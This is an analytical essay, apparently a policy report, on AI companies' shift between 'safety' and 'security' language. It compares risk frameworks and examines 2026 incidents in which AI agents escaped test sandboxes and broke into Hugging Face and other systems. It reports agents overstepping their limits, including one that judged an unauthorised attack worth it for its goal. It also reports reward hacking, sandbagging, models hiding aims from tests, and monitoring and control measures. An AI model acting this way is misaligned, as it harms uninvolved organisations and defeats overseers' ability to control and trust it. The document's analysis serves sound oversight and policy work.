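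Fortune also wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, which is probably wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer, extracted the mission statement from each filing since 2016 and found that OpenAI had edited it over the years. "Safely" seems to have first appeared in the filing for 2022, although earlier versions mentioned safe AI.

The shorter wording had appeared in nearly the same form in OpenAI's public charter since 2018. It also opens the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, where the next sentence commits OpenAI to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". OpenAI still promises safety there, but as a way to pursue its mission and no longer as part of it.

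That distinction could matter in a tax filing because, as Willison points out, the IRS can use the mission statement to judge whether an organisation is keeping to it and still deserves its tax exemption. The effect is probably small in this case, because the 2024 form was the last on which the company claimed exemption as a non-profit, according to Fortune.

Ebrahim connects the new wording with OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a for-profit business. The rest of the edit supports this explanation. OpenAI also deleted the phrase about financial return, which would have been awkward for a company with shareholders, and it did not add "security" or a similar term. Whether OpenAI was following governments is unclear from the date, because the form covers 2024, before Britain renamed its institute, but OpenAI could have written the text at any time until autumn 2025.

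### Anthropic's White House commitments

In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and trust. Anthropic kept a web page on how it was meeting them. In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that several of the commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the missing commitments included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination. Pledges on AI-generated sexual images stayed up.

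Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had not meant to remove the commitments, People of Color in Tech (2025) reported on 6 March. "This isn't a change in substance," he wrote, adding that Anthropic still followed them and was working on a fix. His explanation is believable, because Anthropic had also renamed the page from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub", and text can easily go missing in a redesign.

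The timing still looked bad, because President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI in January and Peter Kyle had ruled out work on bias at the British institute in February. But both institutes needed companies to share information about risks, and neither government had objected to that, so politics does not explain the whole deletion.

By August 2025, Anthropic was grouping its voluntary commitments by subject because, it said, the various frameworks overlapped (Anthropic, 2025). It used the same introduction in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Grouping them this way avoids repetition but makes it harder for an outsider to check whether Anthropic is keeping each of its White House pledges.

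### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) assigned a Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks. The team was to call on other groups, including Superalignment, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, nine months before Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

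The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a change described as streamlining before a public share sale. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

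Both accounts describe much the same arrangement, with a different senior person responsible for each subject, but they differ on whether that amounts to a team. Constantin worried that no single team now saw all the risks together, though OpenAI could reply that Jain does. Dividing the work by subject works well for a risk such as help with a biological weapon, but less well for a model that evades human control. That could be the job of the cybersecurity leader, the self-improvement leader or neither.

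OpenAI did not relabel the work as security in either case. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have since signed the White House Accord, which requires companies to have internal safety teams by the end of 2026.

### How OpenAI rearranged its list of risks

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or to keep developing. It published a trial version in December 2023 and a revised one on 15 April 2025. In May 2026 it added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws.

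| Risk | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Governance framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Included |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only | Included |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Included |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked, under "model autonomy" | Tracked | Under loss of control |
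| AI that copies itself or resists shutdown | Tracked, under "model autonomy" | Research only | Under loss of control |
| Loss of control as a named category | Absent | Absent | Included |

OpenAI must measure a tracked risk whenever it releases a major new model, and prepare safeguards before the model reaches a set threshold. For a research category, it promises only to work on better tests and a clearer account of how the harm could happen. Moving self-replication from the tracked risks to the research categories therefore reduced what OpenAI had to do about it, and this comes closer to a retreat on loss of control than any other change to these policies.

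OpenAI said it would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to repair. It considered its account of self-replication not yet mature enough to track as a risk. It made self-improvement a separate tracked category because self-improvement needed different tests and a hidden acceleration in AI research could be severe and irreversible.

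OpenAI's "measurable" criterion resembles the "demonstrable risks" that Howard Lutnick wanted the American center to concentrate on, and it has the same drawback for risks that are hard to test. OpenAI did not copy the criterion from Lutnick's statement, which came seven weeks later. The company wrote that Meta's framework had partly inspired its five criteria.

OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet its standard for severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It argued that society as a whole would have to deal with persuasion, and said it would keep enforcing its ban on using its products for political manipulation. The company's threshold was lower in 2023, when it defined the highest level of persuasion risk as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

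According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the revision for putting more emphasis on self-replication and on models that evade safeguards, while others were concerned. Both reactions are understandable, because OpenAI had demoted self-replication but had also listed two related problems separately for the first time: sandbagging and "undermining safeguards", which includes deceiving people and colluding with other models meant to watch for trouble.

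OpenAI's revised framework treats misalignment as a possible cause of harm rather than a category of harm. For each tracked risk, OpenAI considers both a malicious user who gets the model to cause harm and a misaligned model that causes it without being asked. Its defences against a misaligned model include close oversight, restricted permissions, and evidence that the model has shown few signs of deception.

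*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, objects that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Those safeguards apply when OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI reasoned that such a model might break through the software barriers around it, leaving the company unable to track any other risk. This is a loss-of-control argument under the heading of cybersecurity. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a model that is poor at hacking could still do damage inside a company by quietly skewing research.

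Loss of control became a named category in the governance framework. OpenAI defines it as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and describes three tiers. A model in the lowest tier can do badly on a test when told to. A model in the middle tier can hide flaws in software that survive expert review. A model in the top tier is so capable and stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

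The company added this category in a document it wrote to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code of practice. The document's four risks are the ones the code requires companies to assess. The legal definitions also made the threshold much lower, so the governance framework covers a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that framework still has no category for loss of control.

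### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The second version, published on 4 February 2025, covered both misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). Ten days later, Kyle announced the British institute's new name.

In September 2025 Google added to its list of risks the possibility that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it, along with a new category for harmful manipulation, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list five months earlier. Google's treatment of misalignment was tentative. Under its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google looks for the point at which a model can reason well enough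 to undermine human control, but the document describes its levels as "intended for illustration only". Google did not say how much of this risk it would accept, although it did for most other risks.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) combines misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains this change and finds the framework improved but still too dependent on the company's own judgement. Combining the two does not necessarily make misalignment a lower priority, because a model that does much of a company's research has more opportunity than any other to interfere with the company's safeguards.

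Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A model reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive systems, and it can work alone and in secret well enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The threshold seems to date from version 3.0, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

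That version also weakened Anthropic's promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of its recommendations for industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On misalignment, it promises to publish reports on what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. It only recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not commit sabotage, which Anthropic expects to do itself but does not guarantee.

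Anthropic's reason was that if one careful company paused while its competitors went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises it would not follow. It also warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse. OpenAI had already given itself some of the same flexibility in April 2025. It may relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without one, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

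Meta renamed its policy from *Frontier AI Framework* to *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It had linked the original to the safety commitments it signed at the Seoul summit. The new version lists three catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta described the section on loss of control as new when it announced the framework.

| Current policy | Is misalignment or loss of control a named category? | Since when |
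|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No, but a misaligned model is one of two ways harm can happen | "Model autonomy" split up in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes, loss of control | May 2026 |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Yes, misalignment, merged with automated AI research | Deceptive alignment covered by February 2025 |
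| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Yes, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Probably February 2026 |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (version 2) | Yes, loss of control | Version 2 |

Only Google has "safety" in the title of its policy, and none of the five titles contains "security".

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had worried about this kind of behavior in its cyber category.

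OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its next model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

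OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet. It also began checking the internal activity of its most capable models at every token, or piece of text, that they produce during training and tests with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

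OpenAI grouped all of this under the headings monitoring, alignment and security. It treated the escape as both a security failure and a sign of misalignment, which is reasonable, since better barriers might have contained the models, and they might not have tried to escape if they had been trained better.

The episode also tested how literally OpenAI would take its Preparedness Framework, which requires it to halt further development of a model with critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra but let some training continue under the new security rules. It could argue that those rules were the required safeguards, and that it had not yet confirmed that Astra had critical abilities. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model it has placed at the critical level.

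More documents on safety followed that month. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September, set out how the company would investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI published six reports of its models behaving in unexpected or worrying ways. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to document a frontier model's safety before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as something to aim for, because these structured arguments about risk, which engineers use in aviation and nuclear power, are hard to make rigorous for AI.

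Safety language never left most company documents. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Safety* page was still separate from the page for its security news. OpenAI now publishes more about misalignment in particular, but "safely" has not returned to its mission statement. In its August statement the company called alignment research "central to our mission" and then gave the mission in the short form. It also does not seem to have published the revised Preparedness Framework that it promised in the same statement.

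### Papers for governments, and the trouble with counting words

Companies sound most like governments when they are addressing governments. In March 2025, OpenAI's proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan included making the American institute a "front door" to the government for AI companies. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's Head of National Security Policy, signed the company's April 2026 cybersecurity plan and wrote in it that wider access to defensive tools could protect communities, critical systems and "our national security".

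By autumn 2026, OpenAI was asking governments to impose "safety and security requirements" on companies that build, run or sell AI models. It also wanted governments and developers to pace the development of frontier AI so that safety could keep up. Its paper on this, *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, is about cyber defence but presents the Hugging Face incident as an example of misaligned behaviour.

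This mixture makes word counts a poor guide to what a company cares about. In the main text of its August statement on pacing, OpenAI used "security" 13 times, "alignment" 12 times and "safety" only twice (counting headings but not the word "cybersecurity"). Most of the security measures in that statement protect the outside world from OpenAI's own models, which engineers in older fields would call safety, so comparing only the counts for "safety" and "security" would give the misleading impression that OpenAI had turned from one to the other. Others could use "security" to mean guarding model weights or national defence, and a count would not distinguish these meanings.

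### Did companies follow governments?

Companies may have changed their vocabulary because the British and American governments had changed theirs. The best evidence for this is from early 2025. Anthropic's pledges on bias disappeared within weeks of Trump revoking Biden's AI order, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April, when the new administration was complaining about censorship. OpenAI may have been glad to drop a politically awkward subject, but it gave a different reason and applied the same criteria to nuclear weapons and self-replication, which had nothing to do with free speech.

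Later changes mostly contradict the claim. Lutnick left autonomous AI systems out of the American center's mandate in June 2025. After that, Google added models that resist shutdown to the risks its policy covers, Anthropic added misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and OpenAI and Meta added loss of control. Although Anthropic had signed an agreement with the British government on the day of the renaming, it still calls its public goals for this work a "Frontier Safety Roadmap".

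Some of these additions match what lawmakers required, so companies did follow governments in that sense. OpenAI said it wrote its governance framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Google added harmful manipulation two months after the European code named it as a risk, and may have been responding to the code. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations. Binding rules seem to have influenced companies' lists of risks more than the names of two government institutes did.

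AI models have become better at hacking, which explains much of the recent attention to security. OpenAI had tracked cyber risk since 2023, but wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in that area. That December it warned that its next models would probably reach the "high" risk level, and set up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Nine months later it placed Astra one level above "high". Companies would have written more about cybersecurity in 2026 whatever governments called their institutes. Better hacking by AI models explains the British renaming of February 2025 much less well, because the renaming came before OpenAI considered any of its models dangerous in this way.

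Companies used the word "superintelligence" before governments did. OpenAI named its Superalignment team after it in 2023, three years before Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt a version of the word.

None of these explanations accounts for the weaker promises at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both companies attributed to competition. Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for outside bodies to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. Neither the British institute nor the American center has that power.

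## Arguments for and against the security vocabulary

Critics say that security language lowers engineering standards, encourages secrecy and draws attention away from catastrophic risks. Supporters say that it gives public bodies a manageable job, brings in experts with security clearances, appeals to both Republicans and Democrats, and encourages testers to expect the worst. In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. These break-ins are difficult for either side's arguments to account for, because nobody had told the agents to carry them out.

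### The safety co-option argument

One of the most detailed critiques comes from the AI Now Institute, and it blames the AI safety field as well as governments. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have borrowed the terms of safety engineering without its standards. Their argument has five steps:

1. A system is safe only by comparison with a threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act.
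2. In a democracy, the public and its representatives set that threshold, and engineers measure the risk.
3. Nobody has set such thresholds for AI through public debate, so AI companies and safety organisations have in effect chosen their own. They justify them by pointing to a race with China and to speculative existential risks.
4. They use the old engineering terms with new meanings, so a test of a model's general abilities can pass for proof that it is safe in a particular use.
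5. Armed forces may therefore approve systems that would fail ordinary safety standards, and civilian standards may weaken too, because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other.

The first two steps draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought experts should calculate the risk but society should decide how much to accept. He held this view during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason to abandon it in a race with China.

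Engineers turn such limits into targets for individual pieces of equipment. On one common scale, a protective function at the strictest level may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the lowest level may fail up to once in ten. American models complied with 8% of malicious requests in the American center's jailbreak test. If refusing were a safety function, that rate would put it at the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because the testers were trying to make the models fail, but it gives a sense of how far current safeguards are from the standards for critical equipment.

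The "safety case" is the clearest example of a changed meaning. In older fields, engineers make a safety case for a specific use in a specific setting, arguing that the system meets an existing threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to set a target for its safeguards, which lets a company both choose the standard and argue that it has met it. They also contrast general tests of AI models with aviation, where regulators certify a type of aircraft against requirements for its intended use.

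They think these new meanings made it easier for politicians to dismiss safety altogether. In Paris, JD Vance contrasted "hand-wringing about safety" with building things such as "reliable power plants", although power plants are reliable largely because engineers worry about safety.

Khlaaf and Myers West mostly criticise how people use the word "safety", so their argument gives little reason to prefer the British institute's old name. They also criticise the testing of models' capabilities, which the institute did under both names. However, they object to putting security threats ahead of safety hazards, because one can lead to the other. For example, a model that fails to protect personal data could help an adversary choose targets.

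The strongest reply questions the comparison with older industries. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that assurance works in aviation and medicine partly because engineers know how the equipment tends to fail, and physics or chemistry limits what it can do. Frontier AI has no comparable limits yet, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for a general-purpose model as an engineer can for a valve. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that such models should therefore be kept out of weapons systems rather than given an easier test. That is a good answer for military use, but less so for chatbots that millions of people already rely on.

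Parts of their paper are also out of date. Published in April 2025, it described loss of control as speculative and claimed that the networks behind today's models could not solve tasks outside their training data. Models have since found previously unknown software flaws and used them to break into real systems. The paper's argument about who should set the thresholds does not depend on its doubts about AI capabilities, and it matters more now that models are more capable.

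In AI Now's statement on the British renaming, Khlaaf was more welcoming than the paper might suggest, approving of signs that the institute might investigate the risks of using frontier AI in defence. But she worried that officials would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and approve systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from partnerships with industry. The British institute only partly meets that condition, since it relies on companies for access to models and has accepted money from OpenAI for outside research.

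### Securitisation and secrecy

Securitisation theory offers a more general reason to worry about the word "security". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of international relations developed it in Copenhagen in the 1990s. In their account, a leader presents an issue as a threat, real or not, to the survival of something people value. If the audience accepts this, the leader can justify measures that would be hard to defend in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

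Applied to AI, the theory predicts that security language will bring priority and secrecy. The secrecy prediction has held up fairly well in the United States. When the government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the company had to disable both for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the government did not disclose its security concern at the time and negotiated privately with the company for 18 days.

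A group of Democratic senators complained in August that even justified interventions can do harm if the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days and a public framework in law (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The order that halted the American center's public reports that June also fits the theory.

The prediction about priority has been less accurate. The center stayed small after Howard Lutnick gave it a mandate focused on security, and President Trump later put other agencies in charge of testing. Officials prioritized cyberattacks, the threat they had named, rather than AI risk in general.

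The British institute kept publishing under its new name, so an institution's name seems to matter less than how officials describe the threat. AI safety advocates have also long made the kind of claim the theory describes, because they warn that AI could cause human extinction. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups warned Senate leaders of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They mostly used the word "safety", and they asked for ordinary legislation with binding standards, independent audits and room for stricter state laws. Warning of a threat to survival can therefore lead to calls for more openness.

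### Do the new names show a retreat?

Seth and Sankarapu, researchers at Lexsi Labs, see the renamings as part of a retreat from verifying claims about catastrophic risk. Their main argument is that laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but most tests only observe what a model does. A model that hides an aim whenever it recognises a test would produce the same results as a model without that aim.

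Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If the model would conceal the aim perfectly, the chance is still 5% after it passes a hundred tests. If it had a 1% chance of slipping up on each test, it would pass all hundred only about 37% of the time. A clean record would then lower the examiner's estimate to about 2%:

(0.05 × 0.37) ÷ (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02

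Tests of behaviour are therefore informative about any model that sometimes slips, though a very capable model might almost never do so. Seth and Sankarapu want outside testers to examine models' internal workings as well as their behaviour, but accept that current methods cannot settle the question.

They cite the British and American renamings, and the summits' change from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", as signs that checking for catastrophic risks before release is no longer the main public concern. But they also write that each change "has an independent cause". If so, the common direction may be partly a coincidence. Their examples also include only names that changed, while Singapore and Canada kept "safety" and Australia adopted it in late 2025.

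The British institute fits their argument poorly, because they count it among the bodies whose testing has grown, and its work on alignment continued under the new name. They also call the trend a qualitative judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 laws and policies in their inventory against the original texts.

Names can show what governments wanted to emphasise in public, and Seth and Sankarapu mostly use them for that, but names give little evidence of how much checking anyone does. California's law on frontier AI is better evidence of a retreat, because it requires developers to report on catastrophic risks but leaves out the outside checks in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

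### The case for security language

Few people seem to have defended the security vocabulary at length. Most supporters simply use it, and one can infer their reasons from what they ask for.

British ministers stressed the advantage of a narrower remit. "AI safety" can cover anything from an unfair hiring tool to human extinction, which is a lot for one small institute to handle. Even Carvão and colleagues, who criticised the American change, accepted that security is easier to measure. But officials can narrow a remit and keep the word "safety", as the European code does with its list of four risks. In Britain, the narrowing left a gap in testing for bias.

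Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has argued for specialist expertise. At a hearing on 30 June 2026, she called for "the right security layers to protect our citizens and our nation" and said this often takes some of the smartest people in the federal government, particularly where biological or nuclear weapons are concerned (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). According to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she wants the National Laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security to take the lead.

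Much of the knowledge needed to test for weapons risks is classified, which is a strong argument for involving experts who work with classified material. It is a weaker argument for the word "security", because the American institute already ran a testing taskforce with defence and intelligence agencies when it still had "safety" in its name. These experts also can't publish much of what they find.

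Security language reaches politicians of both parties. In September 2026, Republican Senator Todd Young pressed the White House for more AI oversight and warned of attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and Anthropic, with 22. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* says the letters treat the agents' escapes as close to a national security problem.

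"Safety" can draw a broad audience too. The groups behind the September letter to Senate leaders include the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive Demand Progress Action. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August about the safety of its products, and Alabama's Republican attorney general issued a subpoena. Politicians may be responding more to the break-ins than to the word "safety" or "security".

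The best argument for security language is probably that security engineers habitually assume an adversary. They can limit what a model can reach without first proving that it is well-meaning. This makes it easier to work around the problem Seth and Sankarapu describe, because good barriers limit the damage whether or not the model has a hidden aim.

Think tanks on the American right have taken up this approach. The America First Policy Institute argues that agents' autonomy makes them both useful and "hard to control", and treats the difficulty of controlling them as a security issue that slows their adoption. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes ways to oversee agents while they run, intervene when necessary and report incidents, which is much the same as what AI safety researchers want.

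However, barriers don't make a model less likely to try again, and the next model may be better at getting past them. People can't watch thousands of fast-moving agents. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that other AI systems now do much of the monitoring. If those systems are unreliable too, assuming that the agent is hostile does not solve the problem.

### The 2026 break-ins as a test case

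In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their hacking test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which a model had entered real organisations' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed similar behaviour.

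Security vocabulary suits these events as the victims experience them. Whoever was responsible, Hugging Face had to remove an intruder and find out what the intruder had taken. It announced the attack five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), said OpenAI had not noticed its agent's activity until after someone notified the FBI. An agency could therefore have opened a cyber investigation before anyone knew that the attacker was an AI agent being tested.

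Computer crime law is harder to apply to attacks by AI agents, because its main offences depend on what a person knew or intended. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control and led to a conviction. He adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, treat a company's liability for what an autonomous agent does as an open question.

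Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the incident to a chemical that eats through its container and spills into the surrounding community. He told The National (2026) that people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails rather than marvel at the chemical. This is a safety argument, although Chaudhry leads the institute's work on AI and national security.

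Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes a similar view. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices". She thinks OpenAI benefits from describing its models as having intentions, because this makes them look powerful and the company less responsible. Security language could also make the company look less responsible if investigators treat the model as the culprit and forget who was running the test.

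OpenAI's own account supports much of her criticism. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm in late June but that the run continued.

Poor engineering let the agents get out, but it does not fully explain why they tried. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely. At least one agent noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then reasoned that it would still serve the goal. This was misalignment, though nothing suggests the agents were malicious. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research similarly accepts the word "rogue" if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model has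 developed malicious goals.

In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That description suits the company's interests, but it is a fair account of how the models reached the internet. It is less convincing as an account of what one of them did next. In all four runs of one test, an older model recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer model stopped when it recognised this.

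### What each vocabulary would lead an agency to investigate

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents would look much alike to a victim, since both involved unauthorised access to its systems. Investigators could tell them apart only by examining what the models had been told and how they had interpreted their situation.

| | Security investigation | Safety investigation |
|---|---|---|
| First question | How did the intruder get in, and what did it reach? | Why did the system cause harm that nobody intended? |
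| Main evidence | Access records, stolen credentials, software flaws | Training, instructions, the model's reasoning, ignored warnings |
| Responsibility | Who broke the law on computer access? | Did the company run the test with enough care? |
| Likely remedy | Repair the flaws and tighten access | Change the training, redesign the test or stop it |
| What it could miss | Whether the next model will try again | Whether criminals could exploit the same flaws |

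OpenAI needed both a security investigation and an alignment investigation. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike advised on its internal inquiry, while METR and Redwood Research separately examined alignment. The alignment inquiry was less independent than a public one would be. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI invited METR to take part and that nondisclosure agreements limit what the researchers can say.

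On 13 October 2026, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, wrote to the White House about the break-ins. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes their claim that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents". That figure covers models evading monitoring and "taking other unexpected actions", so it is not a count of break-ins.

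The senators asked for standards for "advanced AI safety and security", independent testing and more use of AI in cyber defence. They wanted the American center to lead the work on standards, with enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. Government testers would check whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and also whether they escape test environments or break rules on their own. This would restore much of the work on autonomous systems that Lutnick had left out of the center's mandate. Johnson does not list any tests for discrimination.

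Using both "safety" and "security" makes it harder for an agency to set an incident aside for lack of a human attacker. Such incidents could also happen inside government. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), a former chief information officer of the federal cybersecurity agency warns that one could begin with authorised security testing.

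Even so, the senators describe escaped agents mostly in security terms. They want protections against agents that leave test environments, enter outside systems without authorisation or act "beyond their intended permissions". Those protections would have applied to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They would do less about a misaligned agent that stayed within its permissions, such as one that was assigned to write safety tests and secretly wrote bad ones.
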